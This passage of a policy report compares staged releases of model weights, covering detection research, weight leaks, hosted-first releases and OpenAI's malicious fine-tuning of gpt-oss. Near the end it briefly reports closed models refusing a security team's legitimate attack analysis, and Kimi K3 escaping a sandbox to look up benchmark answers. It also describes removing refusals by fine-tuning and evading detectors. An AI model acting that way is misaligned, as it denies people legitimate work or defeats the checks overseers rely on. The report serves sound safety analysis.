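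The detection studies give this argument only partial support. GLTR worked with the smallest GPT-2 and published samples from the largest. Zellers and colleagues trained their own generator, at a cost of about $25,000 for computing and $10,000 for data. Anyone could have trained a detector like OpenAI's RoBERTa model on the samples released in May. Clark and colleagues even found that, for top-40 text, the smallest GPT-2 was as good at recognising the full model's output as the full model itself. (For random samples, larger models did better.)

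Having the weights mattered for studying fine-tuned models, because the public dataset included only one, fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, while an attacker could create any number of others. Researchers with the weights can make such variants, try new sampling methods and generate as much text as they like for training detectors. The Middlebury team could do this before November because OpenAI shared its larger models privately. Researchers without that access could use the smaller published versions as a partial substitute.

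Publishing the weights also helps attackers get past detectors. An attacker who can run both the model and a detector can generate many versions of a text and keep those the detector misses. OpenAI acknowledged that releasing its detector would make evasion easier.

None of this research strictly required a delay. GLTR was online in March, and its makers could have built it just as well if OpenAI had published everything when it announced GPT-2 in February. The delay mattered because it let OpenAI use the credibility scores when deciding about the next release. It was mostly an inconvenience for outside researchers, though OpenAI's dataset made up for much of that.

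### Knowledge without deployment

Gehrmann and colleagues, Zellers and colleagues, and OpenAI all built detectors, but none of them reported that any platform was running theirs before November 2019. Gehrmann and colleagues' detector, GLTR, had 30,000 page views in its first month, but its users pasted in one text at a time. Gehrmann and colleagues left automatic tools for social media moderators to future work. Zellers and colleagues recommended that platforms scan news articles as YouTube scans uploaded videos, with people checking the results.

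Little had changed by October, when Fitch (2019) surveyed the field for the Wall Street Journal in *Readers Beware*. He described GLTR and Grover as tools that anyone could try online, and mentioned a new programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, to defend against automated disinformation. DARPA had announced it only in late August, around the time two students published their full-size copy of GPT-2. Fitch also reported that experts did not yet know of any malicious use of text generators, which gave platforms little reason to hurry.

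The detectors had trouble with other generators from the start. In March 2019 the blog AI Weirdness tried GLTR on text from two of them. GLTR marked Heliograf's articles as predictable, but its results for a film review by a Facebook algorithm trained on Amazon reviews looked much more like those for human writing. *DeepTrust* (2022), a paper on checking financial information, describes GLTR as effective on text from GPT-2 and BERT but worse on text from other models, because it compares a text with the predictions of a model it already has. According to Microsoft's page, the RoBERTa detector is meant to recognise GPT-2 text. Grover did better in one test, where a version trained only on Grover's own articles detected news written by the full GPT-2 with 96% accuracy, though the two models had the same architecture and size.

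OpenAI expected detection to get harder as models grew. Jack Clark told Fitch that larger models might learn to approximate human patterns of writing more closely. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) of the Middlebury centre found GPT-3 significantly better than GPT-2 at producing extremist text. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its API. McGuffie and Newhouse considered the safeguards there strong and worried mainly that somebody would build a copy without such controls.

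By the end of 2019 researchers knew which traces sampling leaves in a text and how model size and text length affect detection. They had also found that fine-tuning defeats much of this detection, and they had a realistic idea of how accurate a detector must be to be useful. *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* calls GLTR a major milestone and lists later detectors that build on it, including one that feeds GLTR's output into a neural network. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years, so the nine months of the GPT-2 release were a reasonable period for studies of this kind.

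Detection research produced very little hardening, meaning defences in use. Platforms had no detector accurate enough to run unattended, and the researchers who built the detectors had no authority over platforms. Companies could first download OpenAI's best detector on the day the full model became public, more than two months after the students had published their own version of the model.

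## Weights that leaked before the planned date

Two students ended the secrecy around GPT-2 by training their own copy, which took skill and a lot of computing power. A closed period can also end when someone with access to the original weights leaks them, which requires neither. This happened to at least four well-known models between 2022 and 2024.

| Model and date of leak | Outsiders who had the weights | How long the weights stayed secret | Planned public release |
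|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Just over 1,000 researchers | 12 days from the hosted release | A few days after the leak |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Approved researchers, number unpublished | About a week | None announced |
| "Miqu", January 2024 | A few early customers | At most about four months | None announced |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Probably launch partners | Unknown | The day after the leak |

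Only Stable Diffusion and Llama 3.1 405B had an upcoming public release when their weights leaked. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks ended restrictions that had no announced end date.

### Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions, comes closest of the four to a delayed weight release. Stability AI, the company behind it, offered a hosted version first and planned to publish the weights soon afterwards. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* mentions more than 10,000 testers making 1.7 million images a day. Meanwhile, researchers could apply to download the weights from Hugging Face, and just over a thousand had received the model by mid-August, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022).

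Solaiman dates the leak to 12 days after the hosted release and presents the case as a staged release that failed for lack of protection against leaks. Stability AI was running two kinds of restricted access at once. It let 10,000 testers use the hosted model and gave a thousand researchers the weights, which was riskier. The leak probably came from one of the researchers, since the testers never had the file, so it is weak evidence against hosting a model first.

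The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated August 17, records that users of the message board 4chan made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the leaked model. Stability AI had planned to publish on August 22, according to Casper, Christoffersen and Yew in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*. They describe the same kind of misuse continuing after the official release, which came with a filter that users could turn off. The leak therefore made this harm start a few days earlier, but most of it would have happened anyway.

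### LLaMA

Meta's LLaMA was a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta began taking researchers' applications for access on February 24, 2023, and decided on them case by case. A week later, a 4chan user posted a link to all four models, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Meta filed takedown requests. A spokesperson told the security news site CyberScoop that the company aimed to share such models with researchers to help evaluate them.

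The model remained available after the takedown requests. In a June letter to Meta, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley still described the model's "unrestrained availability" (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers had received the weights and how Meta had vetted those researchers, so neither fact was public three months after the leak. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers an API or a restricted environment on its own machines instead.

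The senators' evidence of harm was thin. They mentioned people using LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. They also cited Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built from LLaMA and took down after it gave false and troubling answers. A Stanford team could presumably have got the weights through Meta's application process, so Alpaca is little evidence of harm from the leak. The senators described spam and cybercrime as "easy to imagine". They also granted that open models help research and competition.

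Some have doubted that Meta tried very hard to keep the weights private. Meta called their release a leak, but its chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success. This suspicion is reasonable for any developer that profits from wide use of its models, though it doesn't show that Meta wanted this leak. Such a developer loses less from a leak than the public might, and has less reason to pay for strong security.

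### Miqu and Llama 3.1

The French company Mistral had even less to lose from a leak. Around January 28, 2024, an anonymous user put a model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face. A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 to make the model so that the company could quickly start working with a few selected customers. It finished the main training on the day it published its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, so customers had the new model for at most four months before it leaked.

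Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but didn't ask for the file to be taken down. The model was old by then, and Mistral had made progress since. Users benefited, because early tests put Miqu level with or ahead of Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Neither outlet reported misuse, but both wrote within days of the leak, when little could have come to light.

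The leaked copy was quantised: Mistral had stored its weights less precisely so that the model could run on weaker computers. It also carried a watermark, which can help a company find out whose copy leaked and may deter some people from leaking, but can't bring the file back. Mistral could treat the episode as a joke because nobody thought the model was dangerous, but one employee of a customer could have leaked a dangerous model just as easily.

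Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest model, leaked the day before its launch on July 23, 2024. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that it got out through a Hugging Face repository, apparently by accident. The file was almost 820 gigabytes, far too large for an ordinary computer, so few people could have done much with it before the launch. Meta released the model on schedule, and no one reported any harm from the leak at the time.

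Preparing to publish weights creates risks of its own. IBM's *Meta releases new Llama 3.1 models, including highly anticipated 405B parameter variant* announced that customers could use the model on IBM's cloud on launch day, which suggests that IBM had a copy beforehand. A developer that wants partners to be ready on launch day has to give them the weights before release. It also has to upload the weights to a public platform, where one wrong setting can publish them early.

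OpenAI had a milder accident in August 2025. Repositories for its gpt-oss models became visible shortly before launch and then disappeared, according to TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent*. The leak included a configuration file, which describes how a model is built but doesn't contain the weights. OpenAI made light of the leak on the launch page, in a sample question to the model mentioning that some details had leaked in the previous couple of days.

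Attackers can also target the platforms themselves. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion in which an autonomous system of AI agents gained access to some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models, but it was still checking whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data. A developer that stores unreleased weights on such a platform depends on the platform's security as well as its own.

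### Handing out weights and hosting them

LLaMA and Miqu leaked after outsiders received the weights, and Stable Diffusion very probably did too. These leaks are strong evidence against a closed period in which researchers or customers hold copies and promise to keep them private, but much weaker evidence against one that offers only hosted access.

These four leaks don't show that hosted weights are safe. They are a poor guide to how often weights leave a developer's own servers, because all four became known when somebody posted the file in public. A government or criminal group that stole weights from those servers would have good reason to keep quiet, and its theft might never become known.

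A different kind of leak occurs when people use a hosted model without permission. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies so that those companies could strengthen their security before a wider release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which relies on reporting by Bloomberg, says that a handful of people in a private chat group got access on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, but still had access when the story came out about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems.

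This was a serious failure for a programme meant to admit only selected defenders. But the group used the model without, as far as has been reported, obtaining a copy of it. Anthropic could still cut off the group's access, which Meta could not do once LLaMA was on other people's computers.

David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, argued convincingly that a breach "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have got in, but this is a guess, since a breach by one group doesn't prove a breach by another. Still, a developer would be unwise to assume that better-equipped intruders had failed where amateurs succeeded.

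Hosting DALL-E 2 with closed weights gave OpenAI a lot of control over how people used the image generator. OpenAI filtered requests and images and banned users who kept trying to get around the filters. Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case in which anyone had used it to produce particularly offensive images. These controls were of limited use to the public because Stable Diffusion, a comparable model without them, appeared less than five months later.

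These cases suggest what security a closed period needs. The developer should keep the weights on its own machines and let researchers who need to study the model's internals do so there, much as the senators suggested to Meta. If partners must have copies, the developer should choose few partners, send the copies late, and mark each one individually. Contractors, cloud companies and the platform that will publish the file need the same protection as the developer's own servers, because an intruder needs only one weak point.

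Researchers wanted LLaMA's weights so that they could examine and modify the model freely, and they can do less of that in a restricted environment. Stronger restrictions are easier to justify during a temporary closed period than a permanent one, since researchers will get the weights later.

### How the risk adds up

Even a small risk of a leak grows over a long closed period. Suppose the chance of a leak is 5% each month. This figure is only an illustration, and nobody has measured it for any of these models. The chance that the weights are still secret after one month is 95%, and after n months it is 0.95 multiplied by itself n times:

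- after 6 months: 0.95⁶ ≈ 74%
- after 12 months: 0.95¹² ≈ 54%

A developer that plans to wait a year would therefore have a nearly even chance of losing control of the weights before the year is up. To have a 90% chance of keeping them secret for six months, it would have to reduce the monthly risk to about 1.7%.

A longer planned delay gives defenders more time on average, but less than the full extra time, because the weights may leak early. If the chance of a leak is 5% a month, a planned delay of six months yields about 5.0 full months of secrecy on average, and a planned delay of twelve months yields about 8.7, so the second six months add only 3.7. Defenders should therefore do the most urgent work early rather than spread it evenly up to the planned date.

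The number of people with copies matters as much as the length of the wait. PromptRiskDB's *Model weight leak*, an entry in an online catalogue of AI risks, warns that as more people get access, the danger increases and the source of a leak becomes harder to find. Suppose each person with the file has a one-in-a-thousand chance (again an invented figure) of leaking it during the closed period. The chance that nobody leaks it is 99% with 10 people, but falls to 37% with 1,000, roughly the number of researchers who had Stable Diffusion.

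Both calculations assume that each month or person adds a separate, equal risk. But one badly protected platform can expose every copy at once, and the risk probably jumps around launch, when the developer sends files to partners. Stable Diffusion and LLaMA each leaked within two weeks, so 5% a month looks far too optimistic for weights shared that widely. It may be too pessimistic for weights on a well-guarded server, but undiscovered thefts make that rate very hard to estimate.

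### What a leak costs besides time

A planned release usually comes with safeguards and updates that a leaked file lacks. Between the research stage and the public release of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI added a licence with rules on use and a classifier that removes some unwanted images, according to its *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. It also trained the model a little further, so researchers had version 1.3 and the public got version 1.4. People who took the leaked file got it without the filter. This makes little difference to someone determined to make abusive images, who would have turned the filter off, but it matters more for ordinary users, who tend to keep the default settings.

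LLaMA had few safeguards when it leaked. The U.S. Senate letter describes a test in which ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it. Such gaps are easier to excuse in a model meant for researchers who know about them. But a leak makes the research version public, so a developer should not give outsiders any copy it would be unwilling to see in general use.

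A leaked model can also lack documentation. When Miqu appeared, nobody outside Mistral and its customers could say for certain who had made it or what data it was trained on. Users guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantised", and some suspected the company of leaking its own model as publicity. A leaked model also has no clear licence, which deters only companies that obey the law. Careful defenders may therefore wait for an official release while attackers start using the leaked weights immediately.

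A leak can also make the developer's own hosted service easier to attack. Someone with the weights can search for inputs that get past the model's safeguards, and then use them against systems that run the same model. PromptRiskDB lists this among the consequences of a leak. The attacker can run the search on a private computer, so the service's logs would not record it.

The most serious loss for defenders is advance warning. OpenAI published its best GPT-2 detector on the same day as the full model, so if the model had leaked a month earlier, it would have circulated without the detector. An early leak would be more dangerous with a model that finds software flaws, because organisations that had planned their repairs around the release date would still be running unpatched systems. If the theft stayed secret, they would not know that they needed to patch sooner.

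A developer can avoid some of these problems by preparing for a leak before it shares the first copy. It can write the documentation, finish the safeguards, and agree with defenders on how to warn them, so that it can respond within hours. It can't prepare the patches that early, because defenders often need the closed period to find the flaws.

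## Hosted first, weights later: xAI's Grok and Moonshot's Kimi K3

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers avoids the kind of leak that ended Meta's restrictions on LLaMA. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, do this at first, selling access to a new model through their own services. They publish the weights later, though they wait for different lengths of time. No early leak from either company has come to light.

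| Model | First use by outsiders | Weights published | Closed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 3, 2023 | March 17, 2024 | 4½ months |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | August 2025 | 1 year |
| Grok 3 | February 17, 2025 | Promised for about February 2026, still unpublished in November 2026 | 21 months so far |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | 11 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23, 2026 | Planned by November 4, 2026 | Up to 12 days planned |

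### Grok-1 and Grok 2

On March 11, 2024, Musk promised that xAI would publish the language model behind its Grok chatbot within a week. He had been complaining that OpenAI, which he helped to found, had become a "closed-source, maximum-profit company", as the news site Verdict reported. xAI published the model on March 17. According to the company's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), the licence was Apache 2.0, which allows people to modify the model and use it commercially.

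xAI's customers had used a version of Grok trained for conversation, but xAI released the base model from October 2023, as it stood at the end of pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text). What xAI had learned from watching its chatbot in use was therefore a poor guide to what people would do with the release, because a closed period tests only the version that the developer hosts.

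Grok-1, with 314 billion parameters, was the largest language model anyone had made public, according to *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?* (Asif, Choi and colleagues, 2024). But size is an unreliable measure of ability, and xAI announced an improved version, Grok-1.5, twelve days after releasing Grok-1.

xAI took longer to release the weights of Grok 2. When Grok 3 launched in February 2025, Musk said xAI would publish Grok 2 in the coming months, and the weights appeared in August. He called the model "Grok 2.5" and "our best model last year", but the download page, xAI's *Grok 2*, uses the older name and describes a model "trained and used at xAI in 2024".

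By then xAI had replaced Grok 2 twice, with Grok 3 and Grok 4, and other companies had published better models. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* named Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, all Chinese, as the leading open models at the time. Grok 2 seems to have found few users. Its download page has shown 7,813 downloads in a month, and none of the hosting companies that work with Hugging Face was offering the model.

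The licence had also become stricter. Research and non-commercial use are free, but commercial users must follow xAI's guidelines, and nobody may use Grok 2 to develop or train other large models, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. An AI engineer quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* complained of "anti-competitive terms". People waited a year for the weights and lost some of their benefits as well, because the model was by then outdated and they were not free to build on it.

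### The promise about Grok 3

When xAI published Grok 2, Musk wrote that Grok 3 "will be made open source in about 6 months". That pointed to February 2026, a year after Grok 3's launch. On February 8, a user asked him whether xAI would publish Grok 3, and he answered "Yes", according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026).

Grok 3's weights had still not appeared by July, when Reddit users were discussing the broken promise, as *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* reported. That month the company, by then called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5, which Musk described as comparable to Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Grok 3 weights were still unpublished in November.

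Missing this deadline didn't harm security, because attackers can't use weights that stay private. But it matters to anyone who accepts a closed period on the understanding that it will end. xAI had no obligation to keep its promise, and Musk has been more reliable when he promised something within a week than within six months.

According to TechBriefly, xAI usually publishes the previous generation of its model once the newer one is stable. When the delay ends therefore depends on the company's product schedule. A delay like this can last far longer than defenders need, or end before they have done anything, because their progress doesn't affect the decision.

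### Eleven days for Kimi K3

Moonshot opened Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, to customers on July 16, 2026, and announced the same day that it would release the weights on July 27. Independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis placed K3 just behind the best closed models, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026). Anthropic had released the strongest of those models, Claude Fable 5, about six weeks earlier. Unlike Grok 2, K3 was close to the frontier when its weights came out.

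Moonshot released the weights on the date it had announced. Until then, its Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026), showed a countdown, advertised the model's features and offered an email alert. Moonshot gave no safety reason for the delay there. It published a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure along with the weights, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026), and preparing these may explain some of the delay.

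Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions four days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Moonshot did not respond to Krywko's request for comment. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko why a company in this position might want to give its model away. US export controls limit Chinese labs' access to advanced chips, but once the weights are public, other firms can run the model on their own chips, which spreads it much further than Moonshot could alone. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access to people who prefer to buy from the maker.

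Few people can run K3 at home. The file takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. K3 uses only about 50 billion of its parameters for each piece of text, which saves computing time, but the machines must keep all 2.8 trillion ready. Merely holding the file would take about twenty chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each:

1,560 ÷ 80 = 19.5

Moonshot recommends a system of at least 64 such chips. Commey therefore distinguishes the date people can download a model from the date they can use it. The weights alone changed little for a small hospital or an amateur hacker on July 27, while a government or a cloud company could start work at once.

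The hardware requirement acts as a further delay, but people can get around it. Anyone can rent K3 from a company that hosts it, and Chan expected large platforms to offer it soon. Hosts can monitor and ban their customers, but each host decides how strictly to do so, and Moonshot no longer has a say. People also compress published models to run on cheaper machines, and Hugging Face lists ten such versions of Grok 2.

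### Commercial reasons to wait or to hurry

Commey expresses a developer's interest in a simple formula:

payoff = profit − χ × harm

Here χ is the share of a release's harm that falls on the developer. If a company has little legal liability for misuse, χ is close to zero, and the company will choose the release date that earns the most money.

Delaying the release of weights can earn a company money by protecting its subscription income, keeping users dependent on its service, giving it data about how they use the model, and preserving its control over products that others build on the model. The company gets these benefits whether or not anyone builds defences during the delay. Releasing the weights early can also be profitable, because it can attract users and developers, make a rival's product cheaper to replace, or establish a technical standard. Most of the harm from misuse then falls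 on other people.

How long a company waits is therefore weak evidence of how careful or generous it is. Computing capacity probably explains much of the difference between xAI's wait and Moonshot's. xAI trained Grok 3 on about 200,000 chips. A company with that much hardware can serve many customers itself, so publishing a current model would mainly help competitors sell the same model for less. Moonshot was turning new subscribers away, so it gave up less by letting others host K3.

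Competition among open models also pushed Moonshot to hurry. Its K2.5 and K2.6 had each led the open models in Artificial Analysis' index before Z.ai's GLM-5.2 overtook them in June, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Three days after K3's launch, Alibaba, a Moonshot investor, previewed a rival model with 2.4 trillion parameters and promised to publish its weights too.

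### What people did with the time

Outsiders used Moonshot's eleven-day delay to test the model. On July 23, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a preliminary assessment of K3's hacking abilities. Forkast reported that K3's safeguards had failed to stop it from carrying out offensive operations. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for an earlier open-weight model.

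The agencies also tested K3 on a simulated attack against a computer network. The attack's steps run from reconnaissance to stealing data, and the later ones need more specialist knowledge. K3 reached step 17 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. GLM-5.2 had averaged 11 and the leading American models 28.5. K3 therefore performed much better than the models anyone could already download, but well below the best closed models.

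AISI warned that the growing abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot published the weights on schedule, four days after the assessment.

The assessment supports hosting a model first, because the public learned from it roughly what K3 could do before anyone could download it. But defenders then had only four days to prepare, and organisations commonly take weeks or months to install a patch. Moonshot had also stopped taking new subscriptions on July 20, so a security team that first heard of the model from the assessment may have had trouble trying it.

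Two days before K3's launch, the White House announced a clearinghouse that might have helped. Called Gold Eagle, it collects software flaws found with AI and passes them to government and critical-infrastructure defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone repaired those flaws. Gold Eagle was not set up for K3, and there is no public record of defenders using K3 to fix systems before July 27.

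Eleven days was also too short a time to learn how the model behaves. In August, when its weights were already public, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and looking up a benchmark's answers online.

xAI had far more time and has reported even less. Its release pages for Grok-1 and Grok 2 cover the architecture, the licence and instructions for running the models, but no tests for misuse and no work with defenders. xAI may have learned something from a year of hosting Grok 2, but it did not publish any such findings with the weights. Defenders had little reason to prepare for Grok 2 specifically, because stronger open models were already available to attackers.

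### Taking hacking material out of training

With Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot again planned to wait less than two weeks, but it also tried to make the model itself less dangerous. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

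| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the uncut version had improved on K3 by 57 percentage points, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of that gain. Most of the new hacking ability must have come from something other than the deleted material, most likely general programming skill, because finding a flaw to exploit it is much like finding one to fix it. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of AI coding agents, and Moonshot could hardly have removed the rest of its hacking ability without making it a worse programmer.

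Moonshot did achieve its narrower aim. The cuts kept K3.1 Pro from beating DeepSeek's open model on this test, so an attacker who already had DeepSeek's model would have gained little from K3.1 Pro, at least for this kind of task. But a developer that judges its models against existing open ones can release something more dangerous each time a less cautious company publishes a stronger model.

Unlike a delay, removing training material works from the first day, requires nothing from hospitals or software vendors, and would still apply if somebody leaked the weights early. It is also harder to reverse than a trained refusal, because anyone who wants to restore the missing knowledge has to collect suitable material and train the model on it. But much of that material is public in this field, and Moonshot's scores don't show how well K3.1 Pro would do after such retraining. Removal also makes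 the model less useful to defenders, because security teams use the same skills to test their own systems.

### Waiting too long or not long enough

Delaying the weights of Grok 2 and Kimi K3 did little for defenders, for opposite reasons. xAI waited a year, and better open models were available well before the year was over. Once they were, withholding Grok 2's weights protected nobody, and publishing them was safe but gave users little they did not already have. Moonshot published the weights of a model that people badly wanted, and left defenders almost no time to prepare.

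A long wait can also leave defenders without a tool they need. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the company's security team tried to analyse the attack with closed models through commercial APIs, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. Commey recounts that the team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to finish the analysis, which covered more than 17,000 recorded events. Z.ai had published that model only in June. If Z.ai had waited a year, as xAI did with Grok 2, Hugging Face would have had to use an older model. This is a single incident, and nobody has tested how well another open model would have done, but it shows that delaying a release can harm security as well as business.

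Waiting a few months might avoid both problems. Defenders would have time to install at least some patches, and the model would still be worth having. This works only if defenders install them before rivals release the weights of similar models, and open models now trail closed ones by only a few months.

Such a wait would also hurt a company like Moonshot competitively. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 41 days before K3's weights came out, and Alibaba was already preparing a competitor. If Moonshot had held back the weights for three months to help defenders, K3 might have lost its place as the best open model before they were published, and Moonshot would still have lacked the chips to serve its customers. xAI could wait that long, and it kept Grok-1 closed for four and a half months, but it had nothing to gain from using the time to improve other people's security.

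## Releasing when tests allow it: OpenAI's gpt-oss and Thinking Machines' Inkling

A developer can also delay release to test a model before any customer uses it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in August 2025 and Thinking Machines did with Inkling in July 2026. Each company tested what its model could do with its refusals removed, then published the weights on launch day. With no period of closed deployment to learn from, both companies based their decisions to publish on the tests.

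### Two postponements

OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in June 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first delayed it because of a research result he called "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. In July, a week before the next planned date, he postponed it again to run more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. His colleague Aidan Clark wrote, "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not retire the model later as it does with hosted ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported that Altman gave no new date.

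OpenAI published the weights on August 5, a little over three weeks after the second postponement. The larger version, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes, which many home computers have. Kimi K3's hardware requirement gave the world some extra time after publication, but gpt-oss's gave almost none.

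### Making gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI attacked its own model, gpt-oss, using a procedure called malicious fine-tuning. Testing only the finished model would mostly have shown that it refuses dangerous requests, and anyone with the weights can remove those refusals. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then fine-tuned the model as that attacker would, using OpenAI's own training software.

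Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. They first rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

For biology, OpenAI gave gpt-oss a web browser, because the company's earlier work had shown that browsing raises scores on biology tests. It trained the model on public and private sets of biology questions, some of them written with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Early trials showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI had o3, one of its closed models, insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them.

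For hacking, Wallace and colleagues used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. The model could use a command line, common security tools and a browser that blocked pages containing the solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges out of training for use in the final test.

### Results and the decision to publish

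OpenAI rates a model's capability in biology as "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had rated o3 below High, which made o3 a convenient reference point. The open models in the comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
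|---|---|---|
| Know-how that is rarely written down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. These comparisons probably overstate gpt-oss's relative ability, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models in the same way, and an attacker could have improved those too.

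The hacking results were much weaker. Training raised the score on professional challenges by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In five simulated networks, where a model must chain several steps, no model succeeded without hints. Training had little effect because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general errors, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach.

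Repeated attempts might make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. Someone looking for flaws in a private copy of a program could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two grounds for publishing. The first is about how dangerous the model is in absolute terms. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. The second is about how much danger the model adds. At least one existing open model already came close to the fine-tuned model on most of the biology tests.

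The answer to the second question changed while OpenAI was working on it. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which SecureBio found generally weaker than the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI's follow-up tests found that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. By then, gpt-oss added less risk than it would have a few weeks earlier, although nobody had built a new defence against it.

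Outside reviewers had some influence on the method. SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked most urgent. It declined, for example, to use stronger supporting software in every test, because it expected little gain. The Centre for Future Generations objects that OpenAI still decided by its own rules, without external oversight, and by comparison with a "moving target". The objection is fair, since the reviewers could advise but not veto. The think tank also points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests, so OpenAI was held to account partly because it had published so much.

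### Inkling

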